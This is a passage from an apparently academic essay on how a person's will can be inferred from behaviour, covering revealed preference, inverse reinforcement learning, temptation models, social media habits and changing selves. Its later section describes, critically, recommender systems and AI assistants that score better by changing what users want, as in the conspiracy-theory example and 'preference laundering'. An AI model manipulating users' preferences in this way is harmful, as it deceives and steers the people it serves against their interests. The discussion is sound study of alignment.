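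This argument is only as strong as the theories it relies on. In the experiments on Allais's choices and on retirement saving, many subjects broke the axioms of expected utility and stood by their answers. Dietrich and List can reply that economic theories simplify real states of mind, much as a physicist's model simplifies a planet, but a behaviourist can counter that a simplified utility function is only a convenient summary of what people do.

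A better reason for mentalism is that people use preferences to explain choices. If preferring falafel is only a pattern of choosing it, then "she chose falafel because she preferred it" just means "she chose it because she chose it." Beck also imagines that we see the coffee drinker only on quiet days. Her choices then fit a simple preference for coffee as well as they fit a preference for coffee except before meetings, but only one of these can correctly describe what goes on in her mind when she chooses.

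A behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices can also distinguish them, because they would lead to different choices of drink on the morning of a meeting. But if that morning never comes, it is hard to see what could make it true that she would have drunk tea, other than something about her now.

Someone who defines a will as the result of deliberation can't be a behaviourist about it. A person could buy the same coffee every morning after careful thought or out of habit, and the receipts wouldn't show which.

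### A utility function for any behaviour

If utility can depend on anything, every agent maximises some utility function. Let h be a complete history of what the agent does, and define

u(h) = 1 if the agent does exactly what it actually does, and u(h) = 0 otherwise

The stamp collector who pays to go round in circles maximises this function, and so does the woman buying fruit. A stone rolling downhill maximises a function that assigns 1 to rolling downhill. An even simpler function assigns 0 to everything, so whatever the agent does maximises it.

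These functions fit perfectly because they are compatible with any behaviour. A utility function is informative about an agent only if some behaviour would count against it. In the fruit example, the assumption that more fruit is better excludes the function that gives 0 to everything. The requirement that a bundle's utility depend only on its contents, not on the week or the prices, excludes the function for histories.

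The agent must also have a chance to fail the test. If the woman had spent her whole income each week, and it had doubled in the second week while prices stayed the same, her purchases could not have conflicted, because in the first week she could not have afforded the second bundle.

Such restrictions can also exclude things people care about. Schwarz points out that economists often let people value only bundles of goods, but someone may take an apple to leave the banana for a friend. A more flexible approach lets utility depend on any feature, but fits the function to some of a person's choices and tests it on others. A function that depends on the gym member's health, the rain and her tiredness makes a prediction about next Tuesday that could be wrong, while a function that gives 1 to whatever she did last month makes no prediction about that day.

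### Separating wants from errors

A tested utility function might predict the gym member's behavior perfectly and still misrepresent what she wants. If she always stays home when it rains, a function that ranks staying home above going to the gym on wet evenings will fit what she does, even though she thinks she ought to go on those evenings too.

Computer scientists face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers hope to use it to teach AI systems what people want.

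Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't provide the answer. They call the rule that says what a person does in every situation her policy, π. It is the joint product of her reward function, R, and her planner, p, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all her biases and errors:

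p(R) = π

An observer sees only the agent's policy, and many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer would not help to tell these pairs apart.

Suppose the gym member goes to the gym whenever the evening is dry and goes home whenever it is wet. Here are five accounts of why, with the reward for each action:

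| Account | How she chooses | Gym, dry | Home, dry | Gym, wet | Home, wet |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully rational | Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent | Goes if dry, stays in if wet, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak-willed in the rain | Takes the highest reward if dry, stays in if wet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
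| Reverse of weak-willed | Takes the lowest reward if dry, stays in if wet | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The fully rational account uses the trivial utility function, which gives 1 to whatever she does. The fully anti-rational account reverses both the rewards and the way she chooses, so every evening she gets what she does not want. All five accounts predict the same behaviour, but they imply very different ways to help her. If she is fully rational, a helper should leave her alone. If she is weak-willed in the rain, the helper might offer her a lift to the gym on wet evenings. If she is weak-willed on dry evenings instead, the helper should persuade her to stay at home on those evenings.

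Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest account, does not rule out the fully rational, fully anti-rational or indifferent accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program needs only a little more code to work out the person's policy, so no account can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that describes the policy also needs only a little more code to produce the fully rational account, which gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy says and picks the highest reward. The fully anti-rational and indifferent accounts are just as easy to produce. All three are therefore about as simple as any account can be, given a reasonable programming language.

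They also conjecture that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than these three, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is in each situation. This may be wrong. The shortest description of what the gym member does might consist of what she wants and how tiredness affects her, in which case the reasonable account would be about as simple as the others.

But their main conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the rewards takes only a few more symbols, so every account has an opposite that is almost equally simple. Even if the weak-willed account were simpler than the fully rational one, simplicity would not be a reason to prefer it to its own reverse.

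Asking the gym member what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also something she does. If she says she would rather have gone to the gym, then on the fully anti-rational account this can be one more action that gets her what she does not want. Her answer is good evidence only if we assume she usually tries to tell the truth and usually succeeds. Most people would assume that, but they can't learn it from her behaviour alone.

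### What assumptions can add

People constantly interpret one another's behaviour, and they often agree on the interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, which means that they make mistakes at random and make costly ones less often. If V is the value of an action to the agent, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is

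P(gym) / P(home) = exp(V(gym) − V(home))

Suppose the gym member goes to the gym on three of four dry evenings and one of four wet ones. On dry evenings, the ratio of gym visits to evenings at home is 3, so the assumption implies that the gym is worth about 1.1 more to her than home. On wet evenings the ratio is one third, so the gym is worth about 1.1 less. The assumption rules out the fully anti-rational account and lets us measure how strong her preferences are. But it gives the wrong answer for wet evenings, because her mistakes all favour staying home rather than being random.

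Even if we assume that an agent is noisily rational, its choices may not reveal its exact reward function. In 2023 the computer scientist Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible under several assumptions of this kind, a problem known as partial identification. Suppose a walker often takes a path on which she has an even chance of getting wet. Her choices may show that the walk is worth 5 to her on average, but not whether staying dry is worth 10 and getting wet 0, or staying dry 6 and getting wet 4. The difference doesn't affect which path to recommend while the chances stay the same. It would matter if the council built a shelter over the path, because the walk would then be worth 10 to her in the first case and only 6 in the second.

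Observers can also make a weaker assumption, such as that the gym member never goes to the gym against her preference and stays at home against her preference only when it is wet. Her four visits then show that she preferred the gym on those evenings, and the one dry evening she spent at home shows that she preferred home. The three wet evenings at home do not reveal her preference. She therefore preferred the gym on four to seven of the eight evenings. This range is less informative than the answer from noisy rationality, but it is more likely to be true.

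Another approach is to learn how people make mistakes from cases where we know what they want. In the gym experiment by Carrera and colleagues, for example, the number of members who accepted both the reward for coming often and the one for coming less gives some idea of how often such choices are mistaken. But to apply this elsewhere, we have to assume that people make similar mistakes when we don't know what they want.

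Observers may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If one observer thinks the gym member lapsed by going home on a wet Tuesday and another thinks she took a well-earned rest, they can infer different wills from the same attendance record.

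## Which actions count as deliberate and voluntary?

To tell whether the gym member lapsed on Tuesday or took a well-earned rest, an observer has to decide which of her actions express her will. Konya and colleagues class mindlessly swiping through a social network feed as involuntary and hold that it does not express a will. But the swiper is awake, moves his own thumb, can see the screen, and could put the phone down, so there must be another reason why his swiping doesn't count.

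An action isn't involuntary just because it is quick. Konya and colleagues estimate that even the fastest voluntary actions, such as clicking a button, take at least a few seconds to deliberate on and carry out. But a woman who decided years ago to donate her organs can tick the box on a form in half a second, and the tick still expresses her will.

### Four tests

Suppose a man takes out his phone whenever he sits down on the train, and swipes until his stop. A robber with a knife demands a woman's wallet, and she hands it over. An employer puts 5 per cent of a new worker's pay into a pension unless he asks for a different rate, and he never asks. Four plausible tests of whether an action is voluntary give different answers about this habit, this threat and this default option:

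| Test | Swiping on the train | Handing over the wallet | Keeping the pension rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person consciously choose it? | Not if he never decided to start | Yes | Only if he noticed the setting |
| Would good reasons have changed it? | Only a few | Yes | Probably only large ones |
| Does the person endorse it on reflection? | Often not | Yes, given the knife | Probably |
| Was it free of coercion? | Yes | No | Yes |

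The test of conscious choice classifies swiping the way Konya and colleagues want. McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, describe habits as learned associations through which a cue automatically triggers a behaviour. For the man on the train, the cue is sitting down. But a woman who fastens her seat belt without thinking is also acting from habit. If she long ago decided never to drive without it, fastening it still seems connected to her will.

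She passes if we instead ask whether she would have acted differently given a good enough reason. This idea is central to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. She would stop using the belt if she learned that it was likely to trap her in the car. The man on the train responds to fewer reasons. He would put his phone away if the carriage caught fire, but he may keep swiping even after noticing that he is bored and remembering a report he has to read before work. By this test, an action can be more or less voluntary, and his swiping is less voluntary than her fastening the belt.

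Default options are harder to judge, because people may have a reason to accept them. *Cancer, obesity, and legitimation of suggested lifestyles* describes an experiment in which Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues showed 619 Americans a default length for an exercise contract, chosen at random from 8, 12 and 16 weeks. Those who saw a longer default were more likely to choose a longer contract, and they did not compensate by promising less exercise each week or setting smaller penalties. A participant had a reason to follow the default if she took it for expert advice. If she would have accepted any length she was shown, she was hardly choosing the length, though she may well have been choosing to exercise.

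Requiring endorsement on reflection also excludes the swiping if the man gets off the train wishing he had read the report. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he doesn't want to be moved by the desire that moves him. But people can endorse things they did not do voluntarily. A swimmer hesitating at the edge of a cold pool may be delighted when a friend pushes her in. Her delight suggests that being in the water accords with her will, but she did not enter it voluntarily.

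The last test, absence of coercion, can't explain what is wrong with swiping, since nobody threatens the man on the train. It is also doubtful that coercion makes an action involuntary. Aristotle calls throwing cargo overboard in a storm a mixed action, but closer to a voluntary one. Hobbes says that a man who does this acts "very willingly". The woman with the wallet likewise considers what will happen if she refuses, and acts on her conclusion. Her action still expresses a preference, but the threat changes which one. It is good evidence that she would rather lose £40 than be stabbed, but not that she wants the robber to have £40. Similarly, an employee who votes as his boss demands may reveal only that he wants to keep his job.

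Responsiveness to reasons therefore seems the best of the four tests of whether an action is voluntary, but it is difficult to apply to single actions. *Do habits always override intentions?* measured how often people ate 21 kinds of snack over two weeks. People with stronger snacking habits ate more, and people who intended to avoid snacks ate less. Some people had both the habit and the intention, and the totals could not show which of their snacks were automatic.

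A voluntary action can also go against a person's considered preference. The gym member would have turned round on Tuesday if someone had offered her $500, so going home was fairly responsive to reasons. She still thought she ought to be at the gym.

### Brain activity before a choice

Some neuroscientists have doubted whether conscious choices cause actions. If they don't, almost no action would pass the test of conscious choice. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to move a hand whenever they liked and to report when they had decided to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that began before the reported time of the decision. On one interpretation, each person's brain had already made the decision unconsciously.

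Libet's subjects had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same activity comes before choices that people have reasons to make. The 18 participants saw the names of two non-profit organisations in each trial and pressed a key for one of them. In the deliberate trials, they chose which organisation should receive $1,000. In the arbitrary trials, each would receive $500 whichever key they pressed.

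People took 2.3 seconds on average to make a deliberate choice and 1.0 seconds to make an arbitrary one. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings of the organisations 91 per cent of the time, while their arbitrary choices did so 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices. For deliberate choices, five of the researchers' six analyses gave evidence that it was absent, and the other was inconclusive.

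Maoz and colleagues suggest that the readiness potential reflects random fluctuations in brain activity, which determine a choice when nothing else does. Something similar may have happened when the traveller picked the train through Leeds over an equally good one through Sheffield. In a deliberate choice, the value of the options determines what the person chooses. On this view, pressing a key in an arbitrary trial is voluntary, because the person chose to press it, but there is nothing to deliberate about.

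As Maoz and colleagues point out, the experiment weakens an argument against conscious choice but does not show that consciousness matters more in deliberate choices. The explanation for the difference they observed is also less certain than the difference itself. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* describes the evidence that random fluctuations play a role as only indirect so far.

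### Choosing a menu

When someone feels torn between her plan and a temptation, her action shows only which of the two prevailed. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) therefore looks at an earlier choice, about which options she will have later. In their example, someone chooses a restaurant in the morning, when she isn't hungry, and a meal from its menu at lunchtime.

Let u be the value she gives each meal in the morning, if she could fix her lunch then, and let v be how much each meal will tempt her at lunchtime. A menu M is worth

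U(M) = max(u + v) − max(v)

where each maximum is taken separately over the meals on the menu. At lunchtime she eats the meal with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between her plan and her temptation. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting meal on the menu and the one she eats.

Suppose salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and cake has u = 2. The value of each menu depends on how tempting the cake is:

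| Menu | Cake has v = 2 | Cake has v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Salad and cake | 5 − 2 = 3 (she eats salad) | 6 − 4 = 2 (she eats cake) |
| Cake only | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

When the cake's v is 2, she eats the salad, but having to resist the cake lowers the value to her of having both on the menu from 5 to 3. When its v is 4, resisting would leave her with 1, so she gives in and gets 2, the same as if the restaurant had served only cake.

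An observer who saw only her lunch could wrongly conclude that she isn't tempted by cake if she eats the salad, or that she prefers cake if she eats it. Her choice of restaurant is more informative, because if cake did not tempt her at all, a menu with both would be worth 5, the same as salad alone, and she would have no reason to avoid it.

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a person's preferences between menus fit the formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Three are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms applied to menus, with completeness and transitivity combined into one. The other is called set betweenness, and it says that if she ranks menu A at least as high as menu B, then a menu combining the two ranks somewhere between them:

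If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

This axiom rules out some familiar kinds of temptation. Suppose one café offers salad and cake, another offers salad and chips, and a third offers all three. Someone who finds it exhausting to refuse two treats may like the third café least, but the axiom doesn't allow it to rank below both of the others. In the formula, only the most tempting item affects how hard self-control is. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptation could build up in this way, but leave it out to keep their model close to the standard one.

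They also assume that her preferences stay the same all day and that she is only tempted at lunchtime. Removing the cake then clearly makes her better off. If her preferences had changed by lunchtime, it would be less clear which of her preferences should count.

### Commitment, sometimes by mistake

A woman who chooses a restaurant that serves only salad over one that also serves cake gives up an option and gets nothing else in return. If nobody pressured her, she most likely wants to eat salad and expects the cake to tempt her. A voluntary commitment like this is good evidence of a person's will, because she makes it before the temptation arrives and it would be hard to explain if she simply preferred cake.

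She need not expect to give in, since when the cake's v is 2 she would have eaten the salad anyway. *Conquering the inner couch potato* found something similar in an experiment where people could commit in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. The hypothesis that people committed in order to increase their motivation fitted their decisions better than the hypothesis that they expected their willpower to fail.

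But people also accept commitments by mistake. In an experiment by Carrera and colleagues, some gym members turned down a guaranteed $80 both for an offer that rewarded coming often and for one that rewarded staying away. The share who accepted an offer for coming often fell from 64 per cent when the target was 8 visits to 32 per cent when it was 16. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted the offers for staying away, and people who accepted one kind of offer were more likely to accept the other.

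Random errors can create demand for commitment even if hardly anyone would want it after working out its value. Suppose a contract is worth −$5 to each member, because illness or work might keep her away, and members misjudge its value by up to $10 in either direction. Members who overestimate its value by more than $5 will accept it. Those who underestimate it will refuse, but they would have refused without the error too, so their errors don't offset the mistaken acceptances.

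People also make mistakes because they only partly foresee their self-control problems. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment helps people who fully foresee these problems but may harm those who partly foresee them. For example, someone might expect a $20 penalty to get her to the gym, then stay home and lose the $20 as well.

To test the effect of better self-knowledge, Carrera and colleagues told some gym members how often they had come in the past and that people at their gym tended to overestimate their future visits. These members put a higher value on changing their behaviour, but fewer of them wanted the contracts. Members who received the 12-visit offer came about 3.5 more times, but the researchers estimate that the people who chose that contract lost the equivalent of $18.69 each on average, judged by their long-run preferences.

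The value that members put on small rewards for each visit is better evidence of what they wanted. Members could overvalue or undervalue a reward, but these errors tend to average out across many people. When a commitment is a yes-or-no decision, an observer needs to check whether the person would also have accepted the opposite commitment.

### What people do on social media

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a 2020 experiment that tested whether people use social media more than they want to. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. An app on each person's phone measured time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

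Some participants could use the app to set daily time limits, which blocked an app once its time ran out. Limits took effect the following day, so participants had to choose them in advance. Setting limits was optional, but 89 per cent did so. Over 12 weeks, participants with this option used social media for 22 minutes a day less than a control group, or about 16 per cent less. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

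These results could partly reflect the kind of error that Carrera and colleagues found. The researchers also guided participants to set limits that matched the use they called ideal, and they think the limits would probably have had a smaller effect without this guidance. But the effect stayed about the same size throughout, which would be surprising if people had set limits out of confusion or because the feature was new.

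Allcott and colleagues paid another group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their social media use over three weeks. Participants used social media for 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used it for 12 minutes a day less than people who had never been paid, so some of their earlier use was evidently a habit.

The researchers combined both results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, accounted for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of people and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. These estimates depend on the model, but they suggest that people would still choose most of their social media use if they had no self-control problems, so it would be a mistake to exclude all swiping from the will.

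*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why companies may find it hard to tell the two kinds of use apart. It compares a social media company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". System 2 decides whether to open the app, and it wants to see 1/(1 − q) posts on average before it has had enough. Each of those posts is worth v, minus the value W of doing something else. But after any post, there is a probability p that system 1 moves on to the next one before system 2 can stop. The user therefore sees p/(1 − p) extra posts on average, each of which costs her W. If she opens the app, the expected number of posts T and her expected utility S are

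T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so that she wants to see 10 posts. As the feed becomes harder to leave, she sees more posts and gets less out of them, until she stops opening the app:

| Probability p that she goes on automatically | Posts seen | Utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

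A company that measured only how many posts she read would think each change up to p = 0.9 was an improvement. It could not distinguish a feed that keeps her for 14 posts in this way from a better feed that she wants to read for 14 posts, which would give her a utility of 14. So even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could make them worse off.

The model also makes the original example more precise. The user's thumb moves the same way at the fifth post and the twelfth, but by the twelfth she may have had enough. If she opened the app knowing she would probably stay too long, opening it was voluntary even if some of the swiping was not.

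Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's feed showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users. One was the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them, based on predictions of what they would reply to, share or linger over. The other was the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Users then said, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

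Users liked the posts chosen by the algorithm only slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those posts expressed much more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it used the algorithm. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 715 American users, also traces the feed's mismatch with people's stated values to tensions in what they engage with.

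People who give a quick survey answer about each of twenty posts may not be answering deliberately. By Konya and colleagues' standard, their answers also don't reveal a will, because the answers have no agreed effect on the future. Milli and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that use is a poor guide to what people want than that surveys are a good guide.

### Is the considered choice the truer one?

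Kleinberg and colleagues say that one could describe the user in their model as having two conflicting sets of preferences. They assume that system 2's preferences are her actual ones. Someone could object that people's impulses sometimes reflect what they care about better than their considered judgments do.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim escape is theft, and after thinking it over he sets out to turn him in. But when two men ask about his companion, Huck can't do it and lies to protect Jim. If Huck could have committed himself that morning to telling the truth, his loyalty to Jim would count as a temptation in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

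Considered preferences can also be narrow in less dramatic ways. When Milli and colleagues reranked posts by what users said they wanted, the new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Someone who thinks Huck's considered choice is his will can accept all of this, because a will does not have to be wise or kind. Huck should protect Jim whatever Huck's will is, because Jim's freedom matters more. That is a reason to hope Huck fails to carry out his decision, but it doesn't show that he decided something else.

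The defender can also point out that deliberation can take impulses into account. Huck could reflect on why he couldn't betray Jim and conclude that what he had learned about slavery was wrong. A woman who has committed to salad may notice that she is miserable and decide that she cares less about her diet than she thought. If a friend simply served her cake, he would be deciding for her which of her desires was real.

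This reply is convincing only if people get a chance to reconsider after some experience of what they chose. A commitment that expires after three weeks gives them that chance, so a person's willingness to pay for another three weeks of limits on her phone is better evidence of her will than her original decision to set them.

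## Which will counts when preferences change or rest on mistakes?

Someone who pays to keep limits on her phone for another three weeks still wants what she wanted when she set them. People's preferences are often less steady. Suppose a woman halves the value of any reward she has to wait for, whether the wait is a day or a year. She can have a reward of 10 on a certain Friday or a reward of 15 on the Saturday:

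| When she compares them | 10 on Friday | 15 on Saturday |
|---|---:|---:|
| A month before | 5 | 7.5 |
| On the Friday | 10 | 7.5 |

A month before, she prefers to wait for the 15, but on the Friday she prefers the 10, although neither reward has changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research going back to the 1970s in which people plan to wait and then take the earlier reward once it is close.

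She changes her mind because she treats "now" differently from every other time. Impatience alone wouldn't produce the reversal. If she took a fifth off a reward's value for each day of waiting, the 15 would be worth 12 to her on the Friday, and she would still wait. A month before, both rewards would be worth far less to her, but the 15 would be ahead by the same proportion.

Konya and colleagues describe a will as the final snapshot of a person's evolving preferences, the one that motivates her to act. By that description, her will is to take the 10. But she formed her earlier preference for the 15 before the temptation arrived, and all she has learned since is that it is now Friday. The earlier preference therefore seems the better candidate for her will, unless she has a reason for switching, other than the date, that her earlier self would accept, such as an unexpected bill or news that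 whoever owes her the 15 is going bankrupt.

### Choosing for a later self

Preferences also change because the person changes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent years wondering whether to adopt a child. He ranked time with friends above time with a child, but had watched friends reverse that ranking when they became parents, and thought he might too. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which values someone in this position should use to decide.

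His answer is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. If U₁ to Uₙ are their utility functions, the utility of an outcome o for the group is a weighted average

U(o) = w₁U₁(o) + … + wₙUₙ(o)

where the weights add up to 1. She then calculates expected utility as usual, with the probabilities she accepts now.

One of his characters, Aneri, can become a police officer or a conservation officer. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and in the police she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Invented numbers show how the average works:

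| Job | Present self | Later self in that job | Average with equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Police | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, she should choose conservation. Police work scores higher only if her later self's weight is above 0.8. The comparison assumes that a 7 for one self represents more utility than a 6 for another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't support such comparisons, so Pettigrew has to defend a common scale on other grounds.

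Pettigrew holds that rationality leaves the weights given to different selves largely open, though some are more reasonable than others. According to Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), he recommends giving more weight to selves psychologically closer to the present one. He would also give some weight to past selves whose sacrifices the person now fairly benefits from. Another of his characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to sign now but knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign.

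Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but will later want to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. That may be good advice, but it is a poor way to identify her will, since a will need not be morally good. Burri is right, though, that the formula gives little guidance until someone has chosen the weights.

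The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are transformative: they teach a person something she could not have known beforehand, and they can change what she cares about. Someone who has never had a child therefore can't know what her later self would prefer, which is a problem even before she decides how much weight to give those preferences. She could estimate them from what other parents report, but Paul objects that a person who settles such a personal matter from statistics is not choosing authentically. Paul suggests that she could instead ask whether she wants to discover what she would become. She can have that preference now, so it could be part of her will even if she can't predict her later preferences.

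People also can't always decide by asking which choice they will later be glad they made. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until the novel no longer meets them and she wishes she had never bothered, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it.

### Discounting past and future wills

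Konya and colleagues put similar weights into a formula for the value of an action. It uses an alignment score, φ, for how well an outcome accords with a will. Let φ(τ, T) be the expected score of the outcome at time τ by the will at time T. The value of an action at time t is

V = Σ β^(τ−t) × [ Σ α^(t−T) φ(τ, T) + Σ γ^(T−t) φ(τ, T) ]

The outer sum runs over outcomes from time t onwards. Inside the brackets, the sum with α covers the present will and all past ones, and the sum with γ covers future wills. Each of the three factors lies between 0 and 1. A low β gives little weight to distant outcomes, a low α to old wills, and a low γ to wills that people have yet to form.

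These weights don't have to add up to 1, which makes a large difference in a case like that of Pettigrew's Blandine. For years she wanted to be a musician, but she has lost all interest in that and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Suppose she held the old ambition for ten years, the formula counts one will a year, and γ is 0. If α is 0.5, her ten past wills have a combined weight of just under 1 and her present will has a weight of 1, so the formula narrowly favours physics. If α is 0.9, the past wills have a combined weight of about 5.9, and the formula favours the band.

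Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a most prudent life as one that best coordinates and satisfies a person's past, present and future desires. But an assistant who signed Blandine up for rehearsals would hardly serve her will. Such an assistant might also change her will. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an AI assistant that keeps a running average of its user's values and pulls the user back towards that average.

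Konya and colleagues also give a simpler formula, which counts only the present will and does not discount later outcomes. The longer formula reduces to it when α and γ are 0 and β is 1, although they write that β should also be 0. Setting α and γ to 0 leaves only the present will (taking 0⁰ to be 1), but if β were also 0, only the outcome at the present moment would count. It is too late to change that outcome, so every action would have the same value. With β at 1, the longer formula still includes the present moment, which the simpler one omits, but this adds the same amount to the value of every action. The sum over an endless future can also be infinite when β is 1, which is a practical reason to discount at least a little.

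A less obvious problem is that the formula calculates the expected score by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the probability of each later will, as if the two were unrelated. Suppose a woman applies for a job abroad and has an even chance of getting it. If she goes, she will come to love living there, and if she stays, she will be glad she stayed. If a match between outcome and will scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, her expected score should be 1, because she will be content either way. The formula gives one half, because it also counts futures in which she lives abroad and longs for home, or stays home and longs to be abroad.

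### Changing what people want

If future wills count, a powerful system can score well by changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. When a recommender system first shows him some, the experience is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later batch is worth 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, three batches give

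−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so the system does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are in effect pursuing a total of this kind. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's own objectives gradually become what its users want.

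Asking people afterwards whether they approve would not reveal the problem. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein to a test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. The test relies on the judgment of the person nudged, but if a nudge changes her values, she may judge it legitimate only because it changed them.

Counting only what a person wills now does not solve the problem either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, even if he later starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life, valuing it at −10 in every period. A system that served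 only his original ambition would keep encouraging him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and find a flaw in each:

| Rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Use the final preferences | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Use the initial preferences | Can lock them in, or make the person miserable, as with Derek |
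| Use those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Use those held at each moment, but forbid any influence on them | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| Use present preferences and ignore the future | Still rewards quick forms of influence, such as clickbait |
| Use one privileged set, such as fully informed preferences | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
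| Act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last rule. In Bob's case, it requires the system to do nothing, which is probably right. But a teacher who followed it could not introduce a pupil to poetry if the pupil might otherwise have come to despise it.

Kanwal and Tran also consider the rule too cautious. They argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so a system should try to improve a person's well-being while keeping its influence within limits. They propose five constraints. The system should avoid creating conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values. She should be able to endorse what happened, judging by the preferences she ends up with. Her preferences should not move too far or too fast relative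 to a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The constraint on factual beliefs is promising because it would rule out converting Bob to false theories, and applying it doesn't require deciding which of his preferences has authority. Endorsement at the end is less helpful, since Bob would endorse his own conversion and Cheragh would endorse neither of her options. The limit on how far preferences can move could also miss large changes, because Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the average preferences that two policies would produce. A system equally likely to push Bob to the far left or the far right could leave the average unchanged.

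### What a better-informed person would want

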